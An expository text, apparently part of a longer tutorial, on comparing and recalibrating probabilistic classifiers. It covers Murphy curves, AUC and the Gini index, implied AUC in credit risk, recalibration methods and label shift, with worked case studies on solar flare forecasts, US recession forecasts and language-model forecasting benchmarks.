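The order of B and E in each row depends on their running totals over the untreated cases, because an auto-calibrated classifier's scores sum to the expected number of events. B's total minus E's is 0.10, −0.15 and 0.10 after one, two and three groups. The gap between the Murphy curves has the same pattern, with peaks of 0.05, −0.075 and 0.05 at thresholds of 0.2, 0.45 and 0.7, exactly half the differences in the totals. In the general proof, both gaps add up the areas between the distribution functions of the two scores, one from left to right and the other from bottom to top, and they agree wherever the distribution functions cross.

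The curves can also cross just once. Suppose one classifier gives group 1 a score of 0.1 and the other groups 0.567, while another gives group 4 a score of 0.8 and the other groups 0.333. Both are auto-calibrated, and they have the same expected Brier penalty (0.207) and the same AUC (0.677). But the first is at least as good for every user with a threshold below 0.45, and the second for every user with a threshold above it. At t = 0.2 their penalties are 0.17 and 0.22, and at t = 0.7 they are 0.27 and 0.22. Since they tie when all thresholds have equal weight, the first has the lower expected penalty under any proper rule whose weights fall as t rises, and the second under any whose weights rise. Delong and Wüthrich study single crossings in general and establish this weaker kind of dominance, which holds for a subclass of proper rules.

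Murphy curves estimated from real data often cross, as they do for the solar flare forecasts from Korea and Dublin. When they cross, the better classifier depends on the user's decision threshold. Someone who doesn't know that threshold, or who is choosing for many users, has to weight the possible thresholds in some way, and it helps to state the weights.

### AUC and the Gini index

The most popular measure for comparing classifiers is AUC, the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a random case with the event gets a higher score than a random case without it, with ties counting half.

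| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.803 | 0.753 | 0.5 | 0.803 | 0.765 |

A and D have the same AUC because they put the groups in the same order, so AUC alone gives no reason to prefer A to D. Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUC unchanged, so AUC does not measure calibration.

The *Gini index* comes in two versions. In machine learning and credit scoring, it is 2·AUC − 1 for a 0/1 outcome, which is 0 for useless scores and 1 for perfect ones. The economists' version is one minus twice the area under the Lorenz curve, or equivalently

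E|S − S′| / (2 E[S]),

where S′ is the score of a second, independently chosen case. It measures how unequal the scores are and doesn't involve the outcomes at all. For an auto-calibrated classifier, the economists' version equals (1 − b)(2·AUC − 1). The factor 1 − b is the same for all classifiers on a population, so both versions rank auto-calibrated classifiers in the same order. (Delong and Wüthrich omit this factor when they turn to 0/1 outcomes, which doesn't affect their argument.)

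Wüthrich (2022), in *Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration*, proves that the Gini index is a strictly consistent criterion when only auto-calibrated models are compared. Strictly consistent here means that, among all auto-calibrated models based on the same features, the one that states the true probability given those features has the highest Gini index, with no ties. In the four-group population that model is A, and its AUC of 0.803 is the highest among the auto-calibrated classifiers. Without the restriction to auto-calibrated models, D would tie with it.

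The proof uses convex order, in which the true probability is larger than any other auto-calibrated score based on the same features, by the argument about nested information. For a fixed S′, the distance |S − S′| is a convex function of S, so replacing a score by the true probability raises the average distance between the scores of two cases, and with it the Gini index. Wüthrich assumes that the scores are continuously distributed, but the economists' formula in terms of distances works for any distribution.

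### The objection to AUC

The theorem identifies the best possible model, but it doesn't imply that the better of two imperfect models has the higher AUC. The statistician David Hand argued in 2009 that AUC is unsuitable for that comparison, and later wrote with Christoforos Anagnostopoulos that "the AUC evaluates different classifiers using different metrics". Delong and Wüthrich confirm the point for forecasts of any quantity.

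The argument starts from the elementary penalties. Suppose the threshold t is not fixed but is drawn at random from the classifier's own scores. For an auto-calibrated classifier, the expected elementary penalty is then

2b(1 − b) − E|S − S′| = 4b(1 − b)(1 − AUC).

A higher AUC thus means a lower average penalty, but each classifier's average is taken over its own set of thresholds. The thresholds represent the costs that users face, so they should not depend on which classifier is being evaluated.

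The table shows both classifiers under both sets of thresholds. B gives half the cases a score of 0.2 and the other half 0.7. E gives a quarter of the cases 0.1, half 0.45 and a quarter 0.8.

| Thresholds drawn from | Penalty of B | Penalty of E |
|---|---|---|
| B's scores | 0.245 | 0.195 |
| E's scores | 0.195 | 0.2325 |

Comparing AUCs amounts to comparing 0.245 with 0.2325, which favours E. E's lead is much larger on B's thresholds, but B is ahead on E's thresholds. The two figures of 0.195 are equal because both classifiers have the same mean score, so the average excess of one score over the other is the same in both directions. With fixed weights, the result depends on which weights are chosen, and equal weights favour B.

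Wüthrich's theorem and Hand's objection are compatible. If one auto-calibrated classifier dominates another, it scores better under every proper rule, and its AUC is at least as high. A true-probability model dominates every other auto-calibrated classifier that uses the same features, so the choice of weights makes no difference in the comparison Wüthrich's theorem covers. When neither classifier dominates, as with B and E, the AUC ranking can contradict the ranking from a proper rule. The contradiction can be large when the outcome is a quantity. Delong and Wüthrich construct two auto-calibrated predictors with the same mean of 10, one with a variance of 335 and the other with a variance of 43. The first scores much better on squared error but has a lower Gini index, 0.21 compared with 0.26.

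Hand's objection applies to most real comparisons, because the candidates are nearly always imperfect and nobody knows the true probabilities. Hand objects to using AUC to summarize how well the scores serve decisions. AUC is still meaningful when the task is to tell a random event from a random non-event, and E does succeed at that more often than B.

For that purpose, some alternatives use fixed weights. Hand proposed the H-measure, whose weights follow a beta distribution and are the same for all classifiers. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend the discrimination term (DSC) of the Brier penalty, and Delong and Wüthrich also prefer DSC to the Gini index. Like AUC, DSC stays the same under strictly increasing transformations of the scores, so it too measures only discrimination. B has a slightly higher DSC than E, in agreement with the Brier penalty.

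### AUC from the scores alone

Because the economists' Gini index doesn't involve outcomes, it is possible to calculate the AUC of an auto-calibrated classifier before any outcomes are known. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, calls the result the *implied AUC*. As with the ROC curve, the scores alone determine how events and non-events are distributed over them, and these two distributions give the chance that an event outranks a non-event. With m for the mean score, the calculation reduces to

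implied AUC = 1/2 + E|S − S′| / (4m(1 − m)).

For A, the average distance between two scores is 0.3 and m is 0.45, so the implied AUC is 0.5 + 0.3/0.99 = 0.803, which is correct. (The formula for discrete scores in Tasche's appendix leaves out ties at the lowest score and would give 0.792.)

Tasche's application is credit risk. A bank estimates default probabilities from past borrowers and needs to apply them to current ones. Because it doesn't yet know which current borrowers will default, it often has only an estimate of their overall default rate. Many adjustments of the old probabilities would match that rate, and the implied AUC helps rule some of them out. In an example with 17 rating grades, the default rate rises from 1 percent to 5 percent. Multiplying all the old probabilities by the same factor, with a cap at 1, matches the new rate but raises the implied AUC from 0.802 to 0.950.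 That increase would mean that the scores had become far better at separating defaulters from other borrowers, although they rank the borrowers as before. Tasche therefore favours adjustments that keep the AUC roughly constant.

The implied AUC can be badly wrong for a classifier that isn't auto-calibrated. D's scores lie 0.3875 apart on average, which gives an implied AUC of 0.891, but its actual AUC is 0.803. The implied AUC is too high because its calculation treats D's exaggerated scores as true probabilities, as does the calculation of D's apparent Brier penalty of 0.11875.

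Comparing the Lorenz curve with the share of events shows where D is miscalibrated. The quarter of cases with D's highest scores holds 50 percent of the total score but only 44 percent of the events. For A, both figures are 44 percent. The Lorenz curve tracks the share of the total score, and the *concentration curve* tracks the share of events. Wüthrich shows that the two curves coincide for any auto-calibrated model. The gap between them is the plot of cumulative differences from the section on reliability diagrams, divided by the base rate.

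Actuaries use the area between these two curves as a measure of miscalibration. Delong and Wüthrich show that the area can be zero for a miscalibrated predictor, because parts of opposite sign cancel. This happens with the four-score classifier from the section on tests, whose scores are all wrong although its least-squares line is the diagonal. Squaring the gap between the curves before adding it up prevents the cancellation. They still advise against ranking predictors by either the plain or the squared version, because the weights again depend on the predictor's own scores, and they recommend MCB instead.

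## Correcting a miscalibrated score and checking it again

If a check shows that a classifier is miscalibrated, the standard remedy is to keep it and relabel its scores. The ideal relabelling replaces each score s with the event probability c(s), which turns D into A. Relabelling can gain at most the miscalibration term MCB, so an error so small that only a very large record reveals it is hardly worth correcting. For larger errors, an evaluator has to estimate c(s), which is unknown, from cases with known outcomes.

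### Four ways to estimate the curve

*Platt scaling* fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the score. John Platt designed it for support vector machines, whose raw scores can be any real number. For scores that are already probabilities, *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) first converts them to log odds, and the fitted curve is then Cox's line from the section on tests. With log odds, a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 leave the scores unchanged. If the regression uses the probabilities directly, no slope and intercept can do this, so even with unlimited data the method would change A's correct scores to 0.121, 0.267, 0.608 and 0.804. *Classifier Calibration* warns that logistic calibration spoils calibrated scores and cannot repair overconfidence, but both warnings apply only when the regression uses the probabilities directly.

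*Beta calibration* has three parameters:

logit g(s) = a log s − b log(1 − s) + c.

With a = b it is Platt scaling on log odds. Otherwise it can correct low and high scores by different amounts.

*Histogram binning* divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the event frequency in its bin. *Isotonic regression* does the same, but assumes that the calibration curve never falls and uses the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm to choose the bins.

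On the 80-case record, isotonic regression and binning with ten equal-width bins both turn D into A, because the frequencies in the record equal the true probabilities. The table shows the results of the other methods.

| D's score | Event probability | Platt on log odds | Beta | Two bins, split at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.134 | 0.125 | 0.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.248 | 0.254 | 0.2 |
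| 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.624 | 0.638 | 0.7 |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.795 | 0.783 | 0.7 |

Platt scaling lowers D's MCB from 0.01125 to 0.0011, and beta calibration does no better here. Neither method would bring the MCB to zero even with more data, because neither can fit D's calibration curve exactly.

The two bins turn D into B, which is auto-calibrated, but the discrimination term falls from 0.0725 to 0.0625, and no later relabelling can recover the difference. Platt scaling with a positive slope and beta calibration with positive a and b are strictly increasing, so they preserve the ranking and the discrimination. Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two cases, but it ties the cases it pools. Histogram binning also creates ties, and it can reverse the order of neighbouring bins.

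### How many cases the correction needs

Noise in an estimated curve raises the penalty on new cases. Suppose the evaluator has 20 cases at each of D's scores and uses the observed frequencies as new scores. The noise in these frequencies adds 0.00875 to the expected Brier penalty, the same amount by which it inflated the mean squared gap. Relabelling therefore removes 0.01125 from the expected penalty but adds 0.00875. With 15 or fewer cases per score, relabelling would raise D's expected penalty.

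Platt scaling estimates only two numbers. With 20 cases per score, its noise adds about 0.004 and its misfit 0.001, so it does better than the frequencies. The two methods do equally well at about 80 cases per score. With more cases, the frequencies do better because their error keeps shrinking while Platt scaling's misfit remains.

Using observed frequencies as scores also causes trouble near 0 and 1. The chance that 20 cases from group 1 include no event is 12 percent. Binning and isotonic regression would then both assign a score of 0, and the logarithmic penalty would be infinite as soon as an event happened in that group. Practitioners often clip the scores to keep them slightly away from 0 and 1. *Venn–Abers* calibration avoids the problem by running isotonic regression twice, once with the new case added as a non-event and once as an event, and combining the two results p₀ and p₁ into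 p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). In this example p₀ is 0 and p₁ is 1/21, so the score is 1/22.

The methods based on frequencies have better theoretical support. According to *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), Gupta and Ramdas proved guarantees for histogram binning in 2021 that hold for any data distribution, and van der Laan and colleagues later proved large-sample guarantees for isotonic calibration. The smooth curves nevertheless do better in benchmarks. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods on nearly 2,000 pairings of a dataset and a model. For yes-or-no outcomes, the best three on average were Platt scaling on log odds, beta calibration and the closely related quadratic scaling. Binning scored well on ECE but often made the Brier penalty worse.

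The benefit also depended on the classifier. Berta and colleagues counted how often each method beat the others. On older models for tabular data, the best method won about 60 percent of its comparisons, and the uncorrected scores won about 50 percent. On image classifiers, the best method won over 80 percent and the uncorrected scores under 20 percent, though this comparison is based on only 13 experiments.

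Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, tested five methods on 21 kinds of classifier for tabular data. Beta calibration lowered the logarithmic penalty in 67.1 percent of cases and Platt scaling in 49.8 percent, while isotonic regression raised it slightly on average. Their Platt scaling formula uses the raw score, which may explain why it did so much worse than the version Berta and colleagues recommend. AUC changed by less than one percent on average. Strong models such as CatBoost seldom improved. Part of the reason may be that the data used for calibration could not be used for training, and the study cannot separate this loss from the effect of the relabelling.

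### Calibrated by construction

Isotonic regression gives each block of cases the event frequency in that block. Different blocks have different values, so the cases that share a recalibrated score v form one block, and the event happened in a proportion v of them. The recalibrated classifier is therefore auto-calibrated on the record used to fit it, whatever that record contains. On that record, its MCB is zero, every point of its reliability diagram lies on the diagonal, and every moment test statistic is zero. The same is true of histogram binning.

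This guarantees nothing about new cases. Take the six cases from the section on reliability diagrams, with outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and suppose the outcomes were fair coin tosses, unrelated to the scores. Isotonic regression produces the scores 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1, with a mean Brier penalty of 0.111 on those six cases. On new cases with the same original scores, the expected penalty is 0.389, which is worse than the 0.25 from always predicting one half.

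An honest second check needs three separate sets of cases:

1. The training set, to fit the classifier.
2. The calibration set, to fit the relabelling.
3. The test set, to check the result, with the relabelling applied unchanged.

If the check fails, the evaluator may try several other methods and keep the one that does best on the test set. The test set has then been used for fitting, so a further check needs new cases.

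When data are scarce, Platt splits the training data into three parts, trains a classifier on each pair of parts, and calibrates it on the remaining part. The score for a new case is the average of the three calibrated scores. But Gneiting and Ranjan proved that an average of different calibrated scores is not calibrated, so the average needs its own calibration check.

A constant score at the base rate would also pass a calibration check, so Berta and colleagues recommend comparing the mean penalty on the test set, under a proper scoring rule, before and after relabelling. Relabelling cannot improve discrimination, so apart from chance, any fall in the penalty must come from better calibration, while any loss of discrimination raises the penalty.

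### An experiment with insurance claims

Gatti examined how well isotonic recalibration carries over to new data, using the 500,000 synthetic motor policies on which the boosting test had rejected all six fitted models. The scores are expected claim rates, not probabilities. Gatti fitted the isotonic curve to the model's training data, then applied the boosting test to policies held out from both training and recalibration.

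One version of the experiment used 60 percent of the policies for training and 20 percent for testing, and the other used 80 and 10 percent. Since the true claim rates are known, Gatti could also redraw the claims on the held-out policies 100 times and count the rejections at the 5 percent level.

| Recalibrated model | p-value, 60% training | Rejections in 100 redraws | p-value, 80% training | Rejections in 100 redraws |
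|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.080 | 46 | 0.004 | 26 |
| Additive | 0.001 | 32 | 0.010 | 9 |
| Neural network | 0.35 | 65 | 0.008 | 60 |
| Neural network, overfitted | 0.000001 | 98 | 0.004 | 98 |
| Boosted trees | 0.007 | 96 | 0.12 | 54 |
| Boosted trees, overfitted | below 10⁻⁵⁵ | 100 | below 10⁻²¹ | 100 |

Three of the six models passed the test, each in only one version. The linear model and the neural network passed with 60 percent of the data used for training, and the boosted trees with 80 percent. The redraws show that a single pass is weak evidence of calibration. The neural network passed with p = 0.35, but the test rejected the same fitted model in 65 of 100 redraws, when it would reject a calibrated model in about 5. The additive model failed in both versions on the original data, yet it came closest to the calibrated rate in the redraws, with 9 rejections.

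Recalibration helped most models. Without it, the test rejected the linear model in all 100 redraws. Recalibration with 60 percent of the data used for training cut that model's average statistic from 10.3 to 1.8. With up to 100,000 test policies, the remaining errors may be small. But for the overfitted boosted trees, the average statistic rose from 11.4 to 15.4. An overfitted model's scores follow the noise in its training outcomes, so a high score goes with more claims in the training data than it will on new policies. The isotonic curve, fitted to the same data, copies this exaggerated relation. Fitting the curve on a separate calibration set would have avoided this.

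Gatti repeated the exercise on 678,007 real French policies. The recalibrated linear and additive models passed in both versions, the neural network passed in one, and the other three models failed in both.

### When the population changes

Auto-calibration depends on both the classifier and the population, so a classifier that passed every check last year can be miscalibrated this year even if it has not changed. If outcomes from the new population are available, the evaluator can fit a new relabelling to them. Correction is harder when only the new scores and the new base rate are known, as with the banks Tasche discusses.

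Suppose the base rate in the four-group population falls from 0.45 to 0.2, while the distribution of scores among events and the distribution among non-events both stay as they were. This is *label shift*. It would describe a disease that becomes rarer while sick and healthy people look the same as before. Out of 1,000 cases in the old population, 250 received a score of 0.3 from classifier A, and 75 of them were events. The total number of events falls from 450 to 200, so the 75 become 33.3. The total number of non-events rises from 550 to 800, so the other 175 become 254.5. The event probability at this score is now 33.3/287.9 = 0.116. In general, with p for the old base rate and q for the new one, a score s becomes

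(q/p)s / [(q/p)s + ((1 − q)/(1 − p))(1 − s)].

A simpler method, *scaling*, multiplies all scores by the factor that makes their mean equal to the new base rate. A's mean score in the new population is 0.377, so the factor is 0.2/0.377 = 0.531, and a score of 0.3 becomes 0.159.

| Group | New share of cases | A's score | After label-shift correction | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.338 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.053 |
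| 2 | 0.288 | 0.3 | 0.116 | 0.159 |
| 3 | 0.212 | 0.6 | 0.314 | 0.318 |
| 4 | 0.162 | 0.8 | 0.550 | 0.425 |
| Mean | | 0.377 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Both corrections are consistent with the shares of the scores and the base rate, which are all the evaluator can observe. A score of 0.2 for everybody is consistent with them too. The base rate gives only one equation for four unknown probabilities, so determining them requires a further assumption. Scaling assumes that every case's risk falls by the same factor, as it would if a new treatment prevented 47 percent of the events in each group. A third possibility, *covariate shift*, is that each group keeps its old event probability and only the mix of groups changes. If the four groups made up 70, 20, 5 and 5 percent of the cases, the base rate would also be 0.2, and a score of 0.3 would still be right. The observed scores refute this assumption here,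 because their mean is 0.377 and under covariate shift it would equal the new base rate of 0.2.

The choice matters more to some users than to others. If label shift occurred, scaling cuts the MCB of A's scores from 0.039 to 0.003. But someone considering a precaution that costs half the loss it averts would wrongly skip it in group 4, where scaling gives 0.425 and the true probability is 0.55.

Tasche compared eight methods on the credit example from the previous section. The label-shift formula gave a mean default probability of 0.060 instead of the required 0.05. Under label shift, the corrected scores must average to the new base rate, so the label-shift assumption is false here. A variant called *factorizable joint shift* multiplies all the odds by one constant, chosen to make the mean exactly 0.05. This raised the implied AUC from 0.802 to 0.932.

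The other five methods add the assumption that the AUC stays the same, which supplies a second equation. One of them fits a line on log odds, as Platt scaling does, but finds its slope and intercept from the base rate and the AUC, without any outcomes. The choice of method matters to banks because capital requirements depend on a roughly concave function of the default probabilities. Tasche used the square root as a stand-in for that function. Its mean was 0.132 after scaling and between 0.179 and 0.192 under the five AUC-preserving methods, so a bank that relied on scaling could hold too little capital. Tasche regards the higher figures as suitably cautious, but they depend on assuming a stable AUC for borrowers whose outcomes are unknown.

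Outcomes from the new population eventually show which candidate correction fits best, and the cases to check first are those where the corrections disagree most. In the four-group example, these are the cases that A scores 0.8. If their true probability is 0.55, a test at the 5 percent level needs about 120 of them to have an 80 percent chance of rejecting the scaled value of 0.425.

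## Evaluating real forecasts

We know every event probability in the invented population, but an evaluator of published forecasts has only scores and outcomes. Each step of the evaluation is therefore noisy, and there may be too few forecasts to reach any conclusion.

### Solar flares

Solar flares can disrupt communications on Earth, and several agencies publish a daily probability that one will occur. Dimitriadis and colleagues evaluated nine day-ahead forecasts of flares of class C1.0 or stronger. They kept only the 577 days in 2016 and 2017 that all nine forecasts cover, because mean penalties can be compared only on the same cases. Flares occurred on 30.3 percent of those days, so the uncertainty (UNC) is 0.303 × 0.697 = 0.211. The last column below is UNC − DSC, the mean penalty that would remain after recalibrating the forecasts with PAV on the same days.

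| Source of the forecast | Mean Brier penalty | MCB | DSC | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.176 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

All four forecasts have a lower penalty than the constant forecast of 0.303, whose penalty is 0.211. The Korean forecast is almost as well calibrated as NOAA's but has less than half the discrimination. It resembles classifier C, and relabelling could lower its penalty by at most 0.007. Recalibration would make the Dublin forecast better than the Korean one and level with the Belgian one. Even after recalibration, all three would have a higher penalty than NOAA's forecast as issued.

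In the diagrams, the CORP curves of the NOAA and Korean forecasts lie mostly within the 90 percent consistency bands. The Belgian and Dublin curves run well below the diagonal, meaning flares happened less often than forecast. Dimitriadis and colleagues call this overprediction in their introduction, but mistakenly call it "underprediction" in their detailed discussion of the diagrams.

Noise gives even a calibrated forecaster a positive MCB on average. If the forecaster uses ten scores, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, each score s contributes s(1 − s)/577 to the expected MCB before any merging of blocks, for a total of 0.003. The total can be higher with more scores. The 0.006 and 0.007 for NOAA and Korea are therefore weak evidence of miscalibration, while Dublin's 0.034 is far too large to be due to chance.

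The ranking of the Korean and Dublin forecasts as issued is less certain, because their mean penalties differ by only 0.009. If the daily difference between the two penalties has a standard deviation of 0.2, its mean over 577 days has a standard error of 0.008, and the true error is larger because flare days tend to come in runs. The ranking also depends on the probability threshold at which a user acts. The Dublin forecast has the lower Murphy curve for thresholds up to about 0.30, and the Korean forecast has the lower curve above 0.50. This fits the overprediction, since scores that are too high mainly mislead users who should act only when a flare is likely.

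Under the logarithmic rule, the order of these two changes completely.

| Source of the forecast | Mean logarithmic penalty | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 0.449 | 0.027 | 0.191 |
| Belgium | 0.515 | 0.036 | 0.135 |
| Korea | infinite | infinite | 0.085 |
| Dublin | 0.587 | 0.101 | 0.128 |

One day is enough to make the Korean penalty infinite. If the forecast had given 0.01 instead of 0 to a flare that occurred, the penalty for that day would have been 4.6, which adds only 0.008 to a mean over 577 days. The infinite value does not reflect how the forecast did on the other days. A user who keeps the Korean forecast should at least clip its scores.

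NOAA is the clear choice for anyone who can use only one forecast. Its Murphy curve is lower than the Korean curve at every threshold and lower than the Belgian one at nearly every threshold. The Dublin forecast is worth recalibrating, but the gain of 0.034 was measured in-sample. An evaluator would have to fit the recalibration curve on some days and check it on later ones. The sun's activity was declining in those years, so the base rate may have changed between the two periods.

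### Many forecasts in one plot

A contest may have more than a hundred entries, too many to compare by reliability curves on one page. For these, Dimitriadis and colleagues use the *MCB–DSC plot* mentioned earlier, with MCB on the horizontal axis and DSC on the vertical one. Lines of equal penalty have slope 1. The best constant forecast sits at the origin, where both terms are zero, and forecasts above the equal-penalty line through the origin beat it, while those below do worse. NOAA's point is 0.067 above this line and Dublin's is 0.018 above it. Recalibration on the record moves a point straight left to the vertical axis, so the highest point would have the lowest penalty after recalibration.

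The plot for stronger flares, of class M1.0 and above, contains 17 forecasts over 431 days. Such flares occurred on about 15 of those days, or 3.5 percent. The forecast from the Japanese agency NICT has by far the lowest Brier penalty. It uses only scores of 0 and 1, for which the Brier penalty equals the error rate. Its logarithmic penalty is infinite, and most of the 17 forecasts do worse than the constant forecast under the logarithmic rule. The Dublin forecast again discriminates well but overpredicts. With so few events, one or two flares could change much of the plot.

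The Fragile Families Challenge is a harder test of the plot. Its organisers gave researchers rich data on American families and asked them to predict, among other things, whether a family would be evicted. The plot compares valid entries from 160 teams with nine benchmark models from the organisers on 1,103 held-out families, 5.9 percent of whom were evicted. The benchmarks cluster near the origin because they are well calibrated and hardly discriminate. Many teams beat them, but only slightly. For a second outcome, whether the main caregiver took part in job training, no team beat the benchmarks.

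Dimitriadis and colleagues add that recalibrated versions of three of the eviction entries "are bound to outperform the benchmarks by notable margins". That holds for the families in the record, where PAV cannot raise the penalty, but is only likely for new families. The evaluators picked the three entries because they did well on these same families, and about 65 evictions is a small number for estimating a curve.

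### US recessions

The Survey of Professional Forecasters collects probabilities that US output will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared the consensus, which is the average of all respondents' forecasts, with the forecasts of forecaster number 65, who answered more often than all but one of the others. Both forecasts are available for only 61 quarters between 1972 and 2006. Output fell in 14 of them (23 percent), and the uncertainty is 0.177.

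| Forecast | Quarters ahead | Mean Brier penalty | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 1 | 0.118 | 0.045 | 0.104 |
| Consensus | 2 | 0.144 | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Consensus | 4 | 0.177 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Forecaster 65 | 1 | 0.143 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| Forecaster 65 | 2 | 0.207 | 0.043 | 0.013 |
| Forecaster 65 | 4 | 0.212 | 0.036 | 0.001 |

The consensus has a lower penalty than the single forecaster at every horizon. One and two quarters ahead, the advantage comes from discrimination, and four quarters ahead it comes about equally from calibration and discrimination. One quarter ahead, the consensus is less well calibrated. We would expect this from Gneiting and Ranjan's theorem, because an average of calibrated forecasts stays too close to the middle, but the table's 61 quarters are too few to confirm that explanation.

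Sixty-one quarters is a small sample. If a quarter with a score of 0.2 had had the opposite outcome, its penalty would have risen from 0.04 to 0.64 and the mean by 0.01. The calibrated forecaster with ten scores, whose MCB was 0.003 over 577 days, would have an expected MCB of up to 0.027 over 61 quarters. Most of the MCB values in the table are of that order, so they are partly noise, and the difference between 0.036 and 0.043 is too small to interpret.

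The discrimination term has the same problem. If all 61 scores were different random numbers unrelated to the economy, PAV would still find a rising pattern in the outcomes. The expected DSC would be b(1 − b)(H − 1)/n = 0.011, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The consensus forecast four quarters ahead has a DSC of 0.018, which is hardly more. Its penalty equals that of the constant forecast, so there is no sign of useful information at that horizon.

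The record for the consensus alone is longer, covering 195 quarters from 1971 to 2019 with an event frequency of 16 percent. Dimitriadis and colleagues find the consensus reasonably well calibrated at all horizons, with scores that spread less as the horizon grows. They warn that the consistency bands are not formally valid two and four quarters ahead, because the bands assume independent cases. The longer record supports the conclusion that the consensus is informative one and two quarters ahead, and that its remaining miscalibration is too uncertain to correct with confidence.

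### Language models

A language model can state a probability for any yes-or-no question. Researchers often test these forecasts on questions from prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price just before the model's forecast serves as a human forecast of the same event.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, asked eight recent models 287 questions. All the questions date from 1 July 2026, after the models' training data ended, and cover nine fields from finance to weather. The models could search news archives and web pages, and a filter withheld anything published after that date. The study reports accuracy as a rescaled Brier penalty and, separately, an ECE with ten equal-width bins.

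Two of the models show why the separation matters. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had similar mean Brier penalties, 0.173 and 0.181 after conversion back from the rescaled figures, but their ECEs were 0.058 and 0.110. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with 287 forecasts spread evenly over the ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra is therefore indistinguishable from a calibrated forecaster on this record, but a calibrated forecaster would rarely have an ECE as high as Claude Opus 5.5's.

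The two figures also help explain the difference in accuracy. Shifting the scores in each bin by that bin's gap lowers the Brier penalty by the mean squared gap, which is at least the square of the ECE. For Claude Opus 5.5, the reduction is at least 0.012. Noise accounts for about 0.006 of this, and the remaining 0.006 is most of the 0.008 that separates the two models. So Claude Opus 5.5 may discriminate nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra. The MCB and DSC would show whether it does, but the main results do not include them. They also lack a reliability diagram and a calibration test, and they use 0.5 as the constant reference instead of the base rate. GPT-6 Astra declined some questions, mostly political ones, so the two records are not quite identical.

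Wang and colleagues compared the models with humans using Polymarket prices on 54 questions. Six of the eight models came close to the market's accuracy, and the best three slightly exceeded it. The sample is too small to assess calibration, since even a calibrated forecaster could have an ECE of up to 0.14 on that many questions.

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, does report the market's calibration. It scored 23 models on 1,367 Kalshi events that ended before 11 October 2025, three quarters of them in sport. Each event contains one or more yes-or-no markets, such as one for each team that could win a championship, and there were 72,136 markets in all. Every model received the same news summaries and current market prices. The table shows results for three of the models and the market.

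| Forecaster | Mean Brier penalty | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 |

GPT-5 and the market are level on the Brier penalty, given the margin of 0.006 on each figure. All three models did better than the market on ECE. But the models had seen the market prices, and a model that copied them would have matched the market on both measures. The result therefore means that the models adjusted the prices in a way that improved calibration. It does not show that they would be better calibrated than traders without seeing the prices.

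The two columns also weight the cases differently. The Brier penalty is averaged within each event and then over events, while the ECE formula weights every market equally. Events have 53 markets on average, so large events dominate the ECE, and one cannot combine the columns into a decomposition. The published table has intervals for the Brier penalty but none for ECE. Chance would add less than 0.004 to the ECE if all 72,136 markets were independent, but it could add almost 0.03, about the gap between GPT-5 and the market, if there were only as many independent cases as events. Yang and colleagues drew reliability diagrams for the best and worst calibrated models. The best, OpenAI's o3, stood out at the ends of the scale, where its forecasts below 0.1 and above 0.9 were almost always right.

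Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, supply the decomposition that both studies lack. They drew 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions and gave the models only the question, with no search. For Claude Opus on about 1,500 questions that resolved after mid-2025, the penalty was

0.193 = 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215.

The miscalibration has a 95 percent interval from 0.007 to 0.021. Chance alone would produce only about 0.001 with ten bins on a record of this size, so the miscalibration is real. It cancels about a third of the model's gain from discrimination. Even with perfect calibration, the penalty would be 0.181, much closer to the base-rate forecast's 0.215 than to zero. On questions that resolved before 2025, which could have been in the model's training data, discrimination (0.048) and miscalibration (0.023) were both higher. Li and colleagues compare the models with the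 base rate and with one another but not with market prices, which they name as a limitation.

Miscalibration can also make up a large part of a penalty. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on 300 Kalshi questions. Claude Opus 4.5 picked the right outcome 69 percent of the time, with a Brier penalty of 0.227 and an ECE of 0.120. GPT-5.2, with extended reasoning, was right 65 percent of the time, but its penalty was 0.433 and its ECE 0.395. By the same squaring argument, miscalibration accounts for at least 0.395² ≈ 0.156 of GPT-5.2's penalty. The total is far worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always answering one half.

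Few of these evaluations compare the measured ECE with the ECE a perfectly calibrated forecaster could get by chance, although consistency resampling makes this easy. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) includes such a comparison for forecasts of how often AI systems solve benchmark tasks. When each forecast was based on 40 tasks, chance could produce an ECE of up to roughly 4 percentage points, and no model exceeded this. With 1,507 tasks, the limit was 0.6 points, and every model exceeded it, with ECEs between 2.1 and 4.5 points.

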